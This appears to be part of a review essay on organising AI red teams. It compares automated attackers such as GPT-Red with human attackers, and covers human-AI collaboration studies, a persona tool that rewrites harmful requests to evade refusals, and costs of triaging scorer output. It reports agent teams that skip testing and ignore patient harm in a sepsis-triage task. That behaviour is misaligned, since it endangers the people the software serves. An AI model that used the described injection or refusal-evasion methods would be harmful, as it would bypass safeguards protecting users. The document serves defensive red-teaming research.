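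By July 2026 the results favoured AI attackers over human ones. In late 2025, people had tried to hijack AI agents in a contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from that contest and had models write new attacks on GPT-5.1, one of its targets. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the human contestants when it couldn't test its attacks first. It did better when it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still.

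People and software faced the same scenarios and target, but their budgets again differed. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it uses in the later training of its main models, and the paper gives no comparable limit on people's time or attempts. The human result is also an average, so it reveals little about the best contestants. The researchers compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 more fairly, by counting how many of ten data-theft tasks each solved for the same amount of text processed. The two performed similarly on easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. A fair comparison with people would also need a common measure, such as total cost.

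Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, and that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison couldn't test this, because they gave GPT-Red both the scenario and the goal. GPT-Red did find a style of attack that they believe was new at the time, though another group found it independently. So software can find new ways to cause a known kind of failure, which is useful to a developer, but this doesn't show that it would find a kind of failure that nobody had listed.

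Automated attacks also change what is left for people to find. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, the human attacks in the contest's dataset no longer worked on the new model, and GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts. A human team that repeated well-known attacks on such a model would probably learn little. People may have more to find among attacks that use images, take several turns of conversation or get past a model's refusals, because GPT-Red has had less training on these. OpenAI plans to close these gaps, so this may not last.

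### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by a standardised difference of 0.64, which means the average person with AI help outperformed about 74% of people working alone. But people with AI help did worse on average than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23).

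Two experiments from one study show how this can happen. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI system was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI system. Across all the experiments, combinations on average did better than either partner alone when people were the better partner (effect size 0.46), and worse than the AI system alone when it was the better partner (−0.54).

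Later evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to keep a meta-analysis up to date, found the original pattern again in newer and almost entirely different studies. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) argues that the poor average result comes from paying too little attention to human learning. If this is right, red teams may have a particular problem, because people can't easily learn when to trust a scorer unless someone tells them which failures it missed.

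These results apply better to judging failures than to searching for them. In most of the experiments, the person and the machine had to produce one answer, so a weaker partner could overrule a stronger one. When a red team is searching, it can keep every failure that either one finds, so it covers at least as much as the better searcher would alone, though someone has to pay for the extra hours. When the team has to settle on one severity rating, a poor judge can make that rating worse. An organiser should therefore find out whether people or software are better at judging each kind of harm before deciding who has the final say.

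There is also some evidence that mixed groups of people and AI systems search well. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word and could see the best guess so far. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI systems. But the players received a score for how close each guess was, and red teamers looking for an unknown failure rarely get such feedback.

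### What people do with an AI assistant

People don't always use an AI assistant as they intend to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university security contest with 17 tasks. Most had expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in a whole task and ask for the solution. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested, and typically ran a command and reported the result within 23 seconds.

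Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the jobs they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for the rest. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security tasks people had solved with AI, so the gap may reflect skill at security as much as skill at using an assistant.

The researchers also ran AI agents on the same tasks without human help. The best one scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Its developers then gave it occasional help on the five tasks it had failed. In one, the agent kept trying to open a program that its environment couldn't display, until a person told it to examine the code instead. With this help it solved two more tasks, and its new total of 5,700 points would have won the contest.

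That is encouraging for teams that combine people and AI, but it wasn't a controlled test, because the developers knew which tasks had gone wrong and nobody gave the agent the same extra time to work alone. Each task in a security contest also has a definite answer. A person may find it harder to tell that an agent is stuck when nobody knows whether there is a failure to find.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, studied an AI red-teaming tool that rewrites harmful requests as if an invented person, or persona, had made them. Across six models, an existing automated method succeeded in 15% of attempts, and a version that invented expert red-teamer personas succeeded in 22%. The variety of wording rose from 0.59 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. This scale measures how rarely the attempts repeat words, so a higher score doesn't mean they revealed more kinds of failure.

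Eleven practitioners then tried the tool, and several said its suggestions helped them out of repetitive patterns. Those who made more edits to the tool's attempts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that editing is probably a better use of time. A simpler explanation is that each edit gave people another chance to succeed, while writing personas used up time. Participants all had 10 minutes to work unaided first and then 30 minutes with the persona tool, so the study can't show whether the tool made them more successful.

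Invented personas are a poor substitute for people with lived experience. One participant thought most of the rewritten requests sounded like outsiders describing a group. Personas might make the work less upsetting. Participants were more willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote about a fictional character than as themselves, but the researchers didn't measure distress.

### When AI agents leave safety to each other

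A developer could also use a team of AI agents as the red team. The closest evidence concerns agents that build software. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. Sometimes a single agent did the work, and sometimes a manager split it among eight coders that ran on the same model.

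The teams' programs generally missed more cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, they caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that a team of the same model will behave well on another.

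The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm and to try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high because the AI model that labelled the transcripts knew how each program had performed, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

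The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team and averaged across models.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The safety lead had authority to change any part of the program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work. In the news task, combining a lead with a written specification was again the most reliable remedy.

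These findings apply most directly to teams of AI agents, and perhaps only to Anthropic's, since all five models were Claude models. People also do less when they expect others to cover for them, but the causes may differ. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent may ignore a problem because it lies outside its assigned task. A person might ignore the same problem because they are tired or afraid of a manager, and a safety lead might not help with either. Unlike a typical red team, the agents also had a cost target that gave them a reason to accept harm.

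Even so, naming one member to look for failures that cross the boundaries between areas takes little effort, and it seems worth trying in an AI red team whose agents each test one part of a system. The idea that this would help human red teams is only a hypothesis, but a reasonable one, especially if people have begun to assume that the software has checked everything.

### What cheap attempts change for the human team

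Automated attempts can leave people with a lot to read. Suppose software makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them produce a real failure. If the scorer catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers, it flags 585 answers, only 90 of them real failures. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 49 hours. The 90 might also be variants of three kinds of failure, so the organiser should have software group similar answers and have people read a few from each group first.

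Software can also change the best mix of people. In the earlier medical example, security testers were better at finding failure A, a security flaw worth ten points, and clinicians were better at finding failure B, an error in medical advice worth one point. The team could then add software that works independently and has a 90% chance of finding A but no chance of finding B.

| Security testers | Clinicians | Average points without software | Average points with software |
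|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Four security testers are the best team without software, but two testers of each kind are better with it, because the software usually finds A anyway. The differences in the last column are small, and four security testers are still best if the software's chance of finding A is below about 65%. If software and security testers tend to miss the same flaws, extra security testers add even less than the table shows.

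An organiser with good software therefore probably needs fewer people to make small changes to known attacks. Team size should depend more on how many professions, languages and communities the team needs to recognise harm, and on how much there is to read. A few strong attackers are still useful for trying approaches the software doesn't and redirecting it when it gets stuck. Someone should also check the scorer regularly by reading a random sample of the answers it did not flag.

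People should probably search for a while before they see the software's findings or suggestions, so that they don't all end up searching the same areas. After that, the suggestions may help anyone who has run out of ideas. Software is also well suited to retesting, because checking some fixes takes dozens of tries, which would be tedious for a person but is easy to automate.
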